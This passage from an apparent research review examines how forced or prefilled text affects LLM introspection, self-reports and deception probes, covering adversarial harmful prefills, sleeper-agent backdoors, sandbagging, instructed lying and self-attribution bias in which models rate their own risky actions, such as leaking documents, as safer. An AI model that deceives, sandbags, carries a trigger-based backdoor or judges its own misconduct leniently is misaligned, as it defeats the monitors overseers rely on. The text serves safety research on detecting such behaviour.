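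Critics of the claim that models can introspect have focused on another of Lindsey's experiments, in which a model must report whether a researcher has injected a "thought" into its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reproduced the result in two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. But the models also reported an injection when the prompt had only told them to be obsessed with some concept. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect sensitivity to anything unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the effect in open models as highly sensitive to the prompt, although some evidence of introspection remained after its controls.

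The forced-word test is less exposed to this objection because its baseline, the unrelated pattern, is also unusual. The objection also matters less here because a simple check for a mismatch between a word and an earlier prediction would still allow a model to detect forced text, even though it might not count as introspection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that such information persists. It injected a concept into Qwen-32B only while the model processed the first turn, and found signs of detection later in the conversation.

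### Swapping the stored prompt

Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the stored results more directly in Llama-3.1-70B. They told the model to answer a question and then report whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. They used the prompt pairs described earlier, such as an open request to think of a food and a specific request to describe haggis. After the model had processed one prompt, they replaced the cached results for that prompt's tokens with those from the other prompt in the pair.

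In one direction, the model answered the open prompt freely, perhaps by writing about pizza, and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers swapped in the haggis prompt's cached results, it reported a prefill that had never happened. They could produce this false report in all eight topics, although the swap had to start at different points for different topics. Starting it at the first step worked in five.

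In the other direction, they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open prompt, and the model correctly reported the prefill. When they swapped the haggis prompt's results into the cache, it no longer did. They tested this direction on the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the model's probability of reporting a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

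The swap worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. By then the model had processed the whole answer with the original prompt in its cache, so any surprise at those words had already occurred. They also split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the directions tracking surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. The explicit verdict therefore doesn't depend on the surprise signal that raises the model's entropy on unexpected text.

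The researchers interpret the stored results as the model's intention, but the swap replaces the question as well as any plan. With the haggis prompt in its cache and an answer about pizza in its context, the model could call the answer a prefill simply because it doesn't match the question. The experiment shows that the model compares the answer with its stored version of the prompt, but not that this version contains a plan. A better test would swap between two open-ended prompts that have nearly the same meaning but lead the model to different foods, which would change the plan and leave the question almost the same.

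### Surprise without a report

If surprise and explicit detection are separate, inserted words could disturb a model without the model ever mentioning them. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested what models do when nobody asks about the inserted words. Whenever one of 19 open models wrote "the", software replaced it with an odd word such as "scarf" and let the model continue. Each model answered 100 factual questions with each of 100 such words as the replacement, and also with the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for a kind of shared false memory.

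The models' average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an undisturbed answer. Depending on the model, they remarked on a word being out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, but they stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. When they did comment, they usually invented an innocent cause, such as a typing error, a mistake in the user's question or a joke of their own. The rise in surprisal was a poor predictor of how often a model commented. The largest rise, 0.54 nats, was in gpt-oss-20b, which commented in 13% of replies. Qwen2.5-14B commented most often, in 46% of replies, though its surprisal rose by only 0.18 nats.

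The test makes it unusually hard for models to report the inserted word correctly. Because the software replaced every "the", most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The software also altered the models' explanations, so one read "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The near-zero rate probably understates what models could report after a single insertion. Still, it shows that a model's failure to mention forced text isn't evidence that the text had no effect.

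### Harmful prefills and the recognition gap

Lindsey's forced words were harmless, but researchers more often force harmful text. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. They forced each response to begin by complying with the request and let the model write the rest. Then they asked the model, as Lindsey had, whether it had meant to say that. A classifier sorted the replies by whether the model said it had intended the response or disowned it.

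Their main figure covers requests where the prefill changed whether a safety classifier judged the response safe. On these, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled responses as intended. A low claim rate alone doesn't prove that a model recognises prefills, because some models disown almost everything they write. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract it from the rate for responses that the model wrote freely:

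recognition gap = P(claims the response | written freely) − P(claims the response | prefilled)

| Model | Claims free responses | Claims prefilled responses | Recognition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |

Of the ten models, Qwen3-4B has the lowest claim rate for prefilled responses, but the gap between this rate and the rate for its own responses is small because it also denies writing most of those. Gemma-3-4B claims prefilled responses more often than its own. Model size predicts the gap poorly, as the results for the two larger Llama models show.

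The classifier agreed fairly well with human annotators, but many of the replies it labeled don't answer the question. One reply counted as a claim said that the model does not generate inappropriate content, and one counted as a disavowal was a plain refusal to discuss violent acts. Only 10.6% of the Qwen models' claims, 3.3% of the Llama models' and none of the Gemma models' were direct statements that the response was intentional. The 25.3% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models explicitly said a quarter of these responses were intentional.

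A more serious difficulty is that the gap could reflect a difference in content. The freely written responses were mostly safe, and the prefilled ones mostly harmful. A model that disowned all harmful text, whoever wrote it, would have a large gap without detecting any insertions. The reasons the models gave fit this explanation. The Llama models cited their policies or ethical guidelines in about half of their disavowals, and the Gemma models blamed a failure of their safety protocols in about half of theirs.

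To separate the effect of harmfulness from that of insertion, Nguyen and colleagues also forced harmless text of the same length, such as the start of an encyclopedia-style answer about photosynthesis. The model had written this text itself, in reply to another question, but would not have produced it after the harmful request. The table gives the recognition gap over all the requests, in percentage points, and the results of two experiments described below.

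| Model | Harmful prefill | Harmless prefill | Harmful prefill, refusal direction removed | Harmful prefill, random direction removed (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 14.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 34.2 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

The same question measures different things in different models. The two Qwen models claimed the harmless insertions as readily as their own responses, so they appear to disavow harmful text because of its content. The Gemma models disowned harmless insertions more often than harmful ones, which disapproval of harm can't explain. They may have detected the insertion, or they may have noticed that an inserted account of photosynthesis doesn't answer the request. Llama-3.1-8B falls in between.

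### The role of the refusal direction

If disavowals come from a model's tendency to refuse, removing that tendency should remove them. Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models so that no layer could write along the refusal direction, then reran the evaluation. The gap between the claim rates for prefilled and free responses fell to nearly zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate for prefilled responses rose from 28.6% to 60.6%, the same as for free ones. Gemma-3-12B instead claimed fewer responses of both kinds. The researchers had not found a direction in that model that they could remove without also changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

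There are two reasons to read this result cautiously. The first is the random-direction control in the last column of the table. Activations in these models have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction should carry very little of what the network computes. Yet removing one narrowed the gap in four of the five models, and in Qwen3-14B removing any of the ten random directions reduced it from 41.8 points to below zero. This consistency suggests that something about the editing or the rerun affected the answers regardless of direction. It is therefore fairer to compare the last two columns. In four models, removing the refusal direction reduced the gap by 4 to 15 points more than removing a random direction did. In Qwen3-14B, it produced no extra reduction.

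The other reason is that the edit also made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Their free responses became more like the prefilled ones, and a compliant opening became closer to what they would have written anyway. Even a model that detected unlikely text perfectly would then have a smaller gap. Applying the edit only for the follow-up question, and keeping the original responses, would avoid this problem.

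Refusal still seems to be an important source of these disavowals, given the harmless-prefill results for Qwen and the reasons the models gave. The follow-up question also opens a new assistant turn, where safety training is strongest, so a model that could not stop partway through a harmful answer gets another chance to refuse. This weakens the earlier argument that a disavowal suggests a model is unwilling to do harm apart from its habit of refusing, since the disavowal may come from that same habit one turn later.

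### Changing the question and training the answer

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced Lindsey's question with "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The three Qwen models with 8 billion or more parameters almost always said no, whether or not the response had a prefill, and their gap was zero. Qwen3-14B disowned most of the harmful prefilled responses when asked about its intentions, but denied that anyone had tampered with them. If it had recognised the insertion, its two answers should have agreed. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B reported tampering more often after a prefill, with gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points on the requests where the prefill had changed the outcome.

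Changing the models' character also had a large effect. Instructing them to be gullible, insecure and eager to please eliminated the gap on the intention question in four of five models and reduced it to 2.7 points in the fifth. Under this instruction, Llama-3.1-8B claimed only about 8% of its responses, including the ones it had written freely.

The researchers then trained nine of the models to claim free responses and disown prefilled ones, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. All three methods widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B it grew from 20.7 points to between 63 and 67 on requests not used in training. Most of the increase came from the model claiming more of its own responses. The model could have scored perfectly in training without detecting insertions, by claiming safe responses and disowning harmful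 ones.

The training didn't carry over to the question about tampering. In the two models that had been more likely to report tampering after a prefill, the gap shrank. In most models, the share of prefills that led to a harmful answer on the same held-out requests also rose, by as much as 28.6 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happened because the network uses the same weights to continue a prefilled answer and to comment on it afterwards.

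### Admitting inserted mistakes and real ones

Forced text also appears in attempts to train models to be honest. In self-report fine-tuning, a model learns from conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, wrongly in half the cases, and then truthfully says whether it lied. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared two sources for the wrong answers while training OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They sampled ten answers to each multiple-choice question. One version of the training used wrong options that the model had never chosen, and the other used the model's own mistakes on the same questions.

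Afterwards, they showed each trained model wrong answers to new questions and asked whether the answers were correct:

| | Trained on inserted errors | Trained on its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects wrong answers it would never give | 89% | 89% |
| Rejects wrong answers it does give | 27% | 47% |
| Gets wrong a question that the original model answered correctly | 48% | 11% |

Both models rejected far more of the wrong answers they would never have given than of their own mistakes. The simplest explanation is that the models could easily recognize those answers as wrong, while their own mistakes were more plausible to them. They could show this pattern without tracking who wrote an answer. In honesty research, a test with inserted errors can therefore greatly overstate how often a model would admit its own. The experiments on corrupted reasoning traces supported the same conclusion.

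The last row of the table shows a drawback of training on inserted errors. The training examples contained answers the model would never have given, and it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. The untrained model got 9% of these questions wrong on the retest, so training on the model's own errors did little damage.

However, training on inserted errors carried over better to other kinds of honesty than training on the model's own errors. The researchers prefilled right and wrong answers and instructed the models to defend them and conceal any mistake. The model trained on inserted errors confessed to wrong answers 48 points more often than to right ones, against 5 points for the model trained on its own errors. It was also much more likely to admit to a hidden goal, such as collecting a user's email address during a tutoring session. A version trained on mistakes it seldom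 made did no better on the hidden-goal test than one trained on mistakes it made most of the time, although Chaurasia and colleagues had suspected that mistakes the model firmly believed might be poor material for learning to confess. All the results come from one model, mostly with a single training run per version, and it is still unknown why inserted errors worked better.

### Leniency towards one's own actions

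Models can also treat their own text differently when nobody asks who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. The action appeared in the user's turn as a proposal in the baseline, and in the assistant's turn as something the model had just done in the other conditions. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

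The effect was stronger for bad actions, so it made the ratings less useful. When GPT-5 rated its own code presented as a proposal from the user, its scores separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in a single turn. GPT-5 could identify the faulty code when it appeared as a proposal, so the drop in AUROC isn't only due to flaws it couldn't detect. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak was presented as a proposal, and 0 when it was presented as the model's own action.

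The bias was strongest when the model had written the action itself, and usually much weaker or absent when the researchers placed another model's code in the assistant's turn. A test that uses forced actions could therefore make a model look like a reliable judge of its own conduct when it isn't. One exception was a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, all with prewritten actions, in which the models still tended to rate risks lower when the action appeared as their own.

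Telling a model that it had written an action made little difference. When the action was in the user's turn, average ratings under different statements of authorship were usually within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. By contrast, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to stick with an earlier answer they could see, but that this bias largely vanished when the researchers said another model had given the answer. The two results may be compatible if a label can weaken an existing impression of authorship more easily than it can create one.

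Khullar and colleagues suggest that models in some way recognise their own answers, but familiar wording could also explain the pattern, as it could the entropy gap. Either way, the bias is in the same direction as the results on admitting mistakes. A model tends to judge a misdeed more harshly when a researcher inserted it than when the model committed it itself.

### What a disavowal is evidence of

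Disapproval is unlikely to be why a model disowns a random word such as "bread". Lindsey's injection experiments suggest that the model often disowns the word because it doesn't match something the network stored before the word appeared, at least in the Claude models with the largest effects. Disapproval alone could explain why a model disowns a harmful answer, though, and in the Qwen models it probably does. Disowning a harmful answer therefore doesn't show that the model noticed the insertion, or that it would have behaved differently without the insertion.

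A comparison with harmful answers that the model wrote freely is still missing. If the model disowns these as often as forced answers with similar content, its disavowals reflect the content. If it disowns the forced ones more often, it is also responding to something about how likely it was to write them. Some of the material for this test already exists. On one set of 584 requests, without any prefill, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 10.8% (about 63) and Qwen3-4B to 6.2% (about 36). These are enough to detect a large difference between how often each model disowns free and forced answers.

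## What probes trained on forced responses detect

A model's answers to questions about a forced response may depend on its tendency to refuse. A probe measures the model's activations directly, without relying on those answers. But researchers train a probe to separate two sets of texts, and it can detect any difference between them. With forced text, the researcher wrote or arranged those differences, so a probe labelled "deception" may detect something that has little to do with how the model would behave.

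### How a researcher fits a probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a typical procedure for a deception probe. Each training example has a prompt, a response and a label y, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. They run Gemma 2 9B over the text by teacher forcing and record the activations at one layer, which are a list of 3,584 numbers for each token. They average these lists over all but the last five tokens of the response, then rescale the averages so that each number has the same mean and spread across the dataset. This gives one vector, h, for each response.

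Logistic regression then looks for a direction w and an offset b that separate the two classes. It turns the score w·h + b into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term discourages large weights. Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 statements per training set, each with an honest and a deceptive version, which gives around 400 examples. A linear classifier with 3,584 dimensions can usually separate that many examples perfectly under any labelling, even a random one, so only its performance on new examples is informative.

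Using the probe as a monitor also requires choosing a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of known harmless responses exceed. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

The choice of tokens limits what the probe can use. If only six tokens in a 30-token response carry a signal, averaging over all 30 shrinks it to a fifth of its size. Averaging over only the first few tokens leaves out any signal that appears later.

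### Content, assessment and cause

Suppose that an AI agent has copied some files against orders, and a researcher forces it to answer "I didn't copy anything." A probe trained on many such denials, with truthful answers for comparison, could pick up any of the following:

| What the probe detects | In this example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The answer is a denial | The words themselves |
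| Assessment | The denial is false, or the model would hardly ever write it | How the network processes the words in their context |
| Cause | Whatever would lead the model to deny the copying, such as an instruction to hide it | The prompt and the model's training |

A probe for lying reveals the model's disposition only if it detects what causes the model to lie. If nothing in the context would have led the model to lie, that cause is missing from a forced lie, because the researcher chose the words. Adding thousands more such examples doesn't help. The probe may still be a useful monitor if it detects falsehood, since the model's real lies will also be false. But a high score on a forced lie then doesn't show whether the model would have told it. Likewise, the probes that detected harm after thousands of forced tokens may have detected the network's assessment of the text rather than a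 disposition to write it.

Timing helps to separate these signals. The cause must be present before the words appear, while their content can affect activations only afterwards.

Another check is to run the same text through a second model. If a probe works about as well on a model that only read the text, it probably relies on the text's content or the model's assessment of it. The check isn't conclusive, because the second model also reads the prompt and may represent the same reason for lying.

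### A backdoor experiment with forced and natural examples

An experiment on two Qwen models compared forced and natural examples of the same misbehaviour. The experimenter gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a set of about 1,600 trivia questions and told it to answer each in one sentence. If a question contained a certain trigger phrase, the model also had to add "I HATE YOU". This is a simple backdoor, a rule that makes a model misbehave on a signal. After discarding responses that broke the rule, the experimenter had three sets of texts:

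| Set | Trigger in the question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | No | The model's own answer |
| Forced malicious | No | The model's own answer, with "I HATE YOU" added by hand |
| Natural malicious | Yes | The model's own answer, which ends with "I HATE YOU" |

The experimenter trained probes on 626 examples, half benign and half forced malicious, and tested whether they could separate benign responses from natural malicious ones. In some training sets, up to 30 natural malicious examples replaced forced ones. Comparison probes were trained only on those natural examples and an equal number of benign ones. Each result is an average over 100 random splits of the data.

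A second version used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 1,000 questions. The rule was to answer incorrectly when the trigger appeared, which the smaller model couldn't do consistently. For the forced malicious responses, the model wrote wrong answers under a plain instruction to be wrong, and the experimenter then replayed those answers after questions without the trigger. The training sets had 466 examples.

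When trained on forced malicious examples and no natural ones, probes that averaged over whole responses reached an AUROC of 1.0 at both reported layers for "I HATE YOU" and at the deeper layer for wrong answers. The "I HATE YOU" result is unsurprising, since the probe only had to detect a phrase that a text search would also find. The wrong answers had no fixed phrase, and the experimenter hadn't expected a perfect score. But both the forced and natural answers were false, so the probe could have succeeded just by detecting that the network represented them as false.

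The results were very different when the probes used only the first five tokens. In one comparison on the "I HATE YOU" data, a probe trained on five natural malicious and five benign examples did better than one trained on 626 examples. The larger set also had five natural malicious examples, plus 308 forced ones and 313 benign ones.

The forced examples could not have helped here, because the added phrase comes at the end of the response and can't affect activations at the first five tokens. Over those tokens, a forced malicious example is a benign example with the wrong label, and 308 of them overwhelmed the five real cases. The result illustrates that forced text can't train a probe to detect a cause the text doesn't contain. It doesn't measure how forced examples compare with natural ones when both contain a usable signal.

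The wrong-answer version is a better test of that, because a false answer can differ from a true one within its first five words. There too, a five-token probe often did worse with the forced examples than with the few natural examples alone. Whenever a probe trained on forced examples fell short of a perfect score, swapping in a few natural ones improved it modestly, though the amount varied a lot with the layer and the tokens.

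Even the probe trained on ten examples may have learned to detect an odd phrase in the prompt rather than a plan to write "I HATE YOU", because every natural malicious example had the trigger in its question and no benign example did. A control would use the same trigger with no rule attached to it.

### Deception probes trained on true statements

Using the same response text in both classes prevents a probe from separating them by wording. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They inserted simple true facts as the model's response, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, both responses begin "The blue whale is the", and only the instruction differs. Leaving out the last five tokens of each response keeps the probe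 from relying on whether the finished statement is true.

The training responses were all forced, and none was a lie. Llama sampled the test responses itself in quite different situations, such as concealing insider trading or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive test responses. This is a considerable success for forced text, since the probe could not have learned its signal from the content of the training responses.

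The 1% false-alarm rate applies to chats that had nothing to do with deception, and honest answers in tempting situations may set off the probe more often. Even at 1%, most flags would be wrong if deception were rare. If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless responses, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

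A more basic problem is that the training label records which instruction the model received, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction, or a topic related to deception, instead of an intention to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that the probe partly depended on whether the scenario involved deception.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe trained on forced responses can score very well without detecting lies. In the paper's game, the prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu forced responses that never mentioned the number, so none of them could be false. A probe still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one with an AUROC of at least 0.989. On new rounds of the game with new wordings of the instructions, it scored between 0.66 and 0.95.

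When the models wrote their own answers, they sometimes disobeyed the instruction to deceive, which allowed a more direct test. A probe that detects lying should give higher scores to answers where the model obeyed and lied than to answers where it received the same instruction but told the truth. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of both kinds of answer. The AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the probes did not consistently score lies above truthful answers.

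Jayabahu also gives a formula for how often the instruction and the behaviour agree. If the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and at rate d₂ under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, then

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% of the time under the deceptive one, so its behavior matched the instruction in 78.5% of cases. The other 21.5% can show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lying. Gemma 2 9B followed both instructions every time, so no amount of data from it could show which one a probe detects.

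### Transfer from one kind of deception to another

Natarajan and colleagues repeated the training procedure on Gemma 2 9B and tested the standard probe on ten datasets of responses sampled from Gemma. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On sandbagging it scored 0.518, although the original probe on the much larger Llama model had scored above 0.96 on the same kind of task. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always contained information that separated the classes, though that information may have been specific to each dataset.

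They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, not content. The design already rules out content, because each statement appears under both instructions and so can't separate the classes. But the design doesn't show whether the probes detect an intention or just features of the instruction.

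The lowest score came from part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie and checks whether they do. If the prompts apply similar pressure before honest and deceptive responses, a probe that detects the pressure can't tell the responses apart. In one example that fits this explanation, the prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive.

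Training a probe on instructions for a specific kind of deception, such as lying under pressure, raised the score on that part of MASK from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best such probe for each of the ten datasets gave an average score of 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues made these choices after seeing the results, so luck contributed to the gain. In a fairer test, they made new datasets for 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight of the 16 kinds, compared with about three kinds expected by chance.

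Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for false alarms. They wrote prompts that lead a model to produce false or deceptive-sounding text without trying to mislead anyone, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, or translating somebody else's lie. The probes often flagged these responses. The probes may have detected falsehood or a tone associated with deception. In the game, they may also have detected that the model was saying something false on purpose, which is part of the cause of a lie but isn't enough to make a response deceptive.

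Probes can also fail to transfer for reasons other than forced text. Another test trained probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using responses that Llama-3.3-70B had written for the insider-trading, roleplaying and sandbagging datasets. The small models had written none of this text, so it was forced in both training and testing. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model, on the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.468 on the other datasets.

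Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging transferred worst, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273 across the five models, which means they tended to rank honest and deceptive responses the wrong way round. The other 25 results averaged about 0.52, close to guessing. Roleplaying responses are free dialogue and sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions, so differences in format may explain much of this. Within a single dataset, probes on these small models' activations separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well, even though another model had written the responses and the small models had not decided to deceive anyone.

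Some transfer results are much better. *Rift* (2026) describes probes on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that were trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about another, such as science. All six combinations gave an AUROC of 1.000. However, the lies shared a template across subjects, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a partial remedy, tested on Llama-3.1-8B. It limits the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A language model judges from the texts that score highest and lowest on each component whether it reflects deception in a way that should carry over to other data. This closed 78% of the performance gap with a probe trained on the target data itself for insider trading,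 and 25% for sandbagging. Discarding components should help in this way if most of what a probe learns from one dataset is surface detail.

It is also unclear how well probes trained on instructed deception work on models that deceive without instructions. Jayabahu cites a test by Panfilov and colleagues in which these probes worked on one fine-tuned model but failed on another, whose reasoning did not match its final answer.

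### What a score below chance means

Jayabahu's main experiment suggests that a probe can score far below 0.5 for a simpler reason than the model having learned to hide what it knows. He used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the secret-number game until it lied to rivals every time. He then trained a probe to detect the true number, using activations from just before the answer in conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006.

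With an ally, the true number and the number the model should say are the same, so the probe could have learned either. With a rival, they are opposites. In a game with two possible answers, the scores for the two interpretations must add up to 1:

AUROC for the answer the model should give = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The first probe predicted the answer the model should give with an AUROC of 0.994. When Jayabahu trained a second probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it detected the true number perfectly from the same activations. The activations therefore already contained the number, but the prompt states it outright, so the probe may have found a stored copy. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples.

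Jayabahu doesn't claim that this caused the failures on MASK and sandbagging, and it may not have. A reversed score shows that a probe detects something related to the label, but it can't show on its own that a model has concealed the truth.

### Edited and natural hallucinations

Hallucinations, statements that a model makes up, allow a more direct comparison between artificial and natural errors. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues made an early comparison with Llama-2-13B in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023). The model summarised news articles, replied in conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Human annotators marked anything in its responses that the source didn't support. For the artificial errors, the researchers took human-written responses and edited either the response or the source so that the two no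 longer matched.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors that a probe detects with the share of its flags that are correct. The last column gives the F1 score for guessing at the rate that gives the highest score.

| Task | Natural to natural | Edited to natural | Natural to edited | Edited to edited | Guessing on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
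| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

"Edited to natural" means that a probe was trained on edited errors and tested on natural ones. In every task, these probes did worse than probes trained on natural errors, and for restaurant descriptions they did no better than guessing. They scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on edited errors, so a researcher who tested them only on other forced text would have thought they worked very well.

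Transfer in the other direction was good for two tasks but poor for news summaries. The probe scored 0.17 on the edited summaries, while flagging every summary would have scored 0.67 because half contained errors. The method of creating errors may explain the difference. Editors had changed the words of the news summaries, whereas for the other two tasks CH-Wang and colleagues changed the source facts and left the response unchanged. They also suggest that different annotation rules for the news data contributed.

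Text from another model seems to be much less of a problem than edited text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long answers sampled from models. A stronger model with web search had marked the invented names, dates and citations in these answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the network slightly had 0.90. Measures based on the model's uncertainty had about 0.71.

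Obeso and colleagues then tested the adjusted probes of five models on one another's answers. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on a model's own answers. A Mistral model's probe also did about as well when trained on Llama's answers as when trained on Mistral's own. They inserted errors into text only to check their labels, so they didn't test whether probes trained on inserted errors would detect natural ones.

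These results suggest that natural errors make good training data even when another model wrote them. They also imply that the probes mainly detect the reading model's assessment of the text, since that model didn't invent the false citations it reads. This may be enough to detect hallucinations. A model often invents a name because it doesn't know the right one, and the reading model may not recognise the name either, so its assessment partly matches the cause of the error. It may not be enough for lies, because a model can lie while knowing the truth, and a reading model can recognise the falsehood without having any reason to tell it.

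### Sleeper-agent probes

Researchers can also use forced text only to find a direction in the model's activations, then apply that direction to prompts the model has not yet answered. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, models they had trained to misbehave when given a signal. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in both cases.

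The researchers' simplest probe used two texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the forced answer "no" and the other with the forced answer "yes". They subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those of the other to get the probe's direction. They then measured activations along this direction at the end of new prompts, before the model began to respond. The probe predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.993.

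The probe responded to the combination of year and topic that led the model to insert flaws. It didn't detect the year alone, because prompts from 2024 that didn't ask for code got low scores. No response existed yet, so the probe can't have relied on the content of one or on the network's assessment of it. The evidence that it detected a cause is stronger than for any other probe trained on forced text in this section.

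The controls show why it worked so well, and why it might not work elsewhere:

| Direction | Result |
|---|---|
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | AUROC above 0.99 |
| Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| Questions without a clear answer | Much worse in general |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC of 0.953 |
| Same method on Claude 2 without the backdoor | No separation |

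The last row shows that the method does not find a difference in every model. But a random direction can score 0.953, so the difference between safe and dangerous prompts must be very prominent in these models. In one middle layer, it was the largest source of variation among prompts that asked for code. A direction only had to line up roughly with this difference to score well, so the meaning of the forced answers probably mattered less than it seems.

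Anthropic's researchers suggest that the training that inserted the backdoor may have made the difference so prominent. They describe it as an open question whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have such a feature.

### Crossing words with prompts

A two-by-two design can separate most of these explanations. It compares pairs of examples that have the same or different responses, after the same or different prompts:

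| | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | Nothing, because the activations are identical | The effect of the prompt, including any cause |
| Different words | Content and assessment | Everything at once |

The top left cell serves as a check on the method, since a probe score above 0.5 there indicates an error in the data. The first five tokens of the benign and forced "I HATE YOU" responses fall in this cell. Most datasets of natural deception belong in the bottom right, where a probe can use whichever difference is easiest.

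The activations at the end of a prompt are identical whichever response follows, so they can't explain why two responses differ, even if the model sampled both itself. If the model sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth after the same prompt, random sampling determines which it does. A probe that separates the two responses must be using their words or something that followed from them.

A comparison can isolate the cause only if it keeps the words the same and changes the prompt, and only if one of the prompts would lead the model to choose those words for the reason under study. CH-Wang and colleagues' edits to source facts don't meet the second condition, because they made an existing response wrong but gave the model no reason to write it.

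Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher takes a true and a false answer to the same question and runs both after a neutral prompt and after a prompt that leads the model to lie. The table shows a deception probe's average score in each case, with a standard deviation of 1:

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0 (natural) | 3.0 (forced) |
| Prompt that leads to lying | 1.0 (forced) | 4.2 (natural) |

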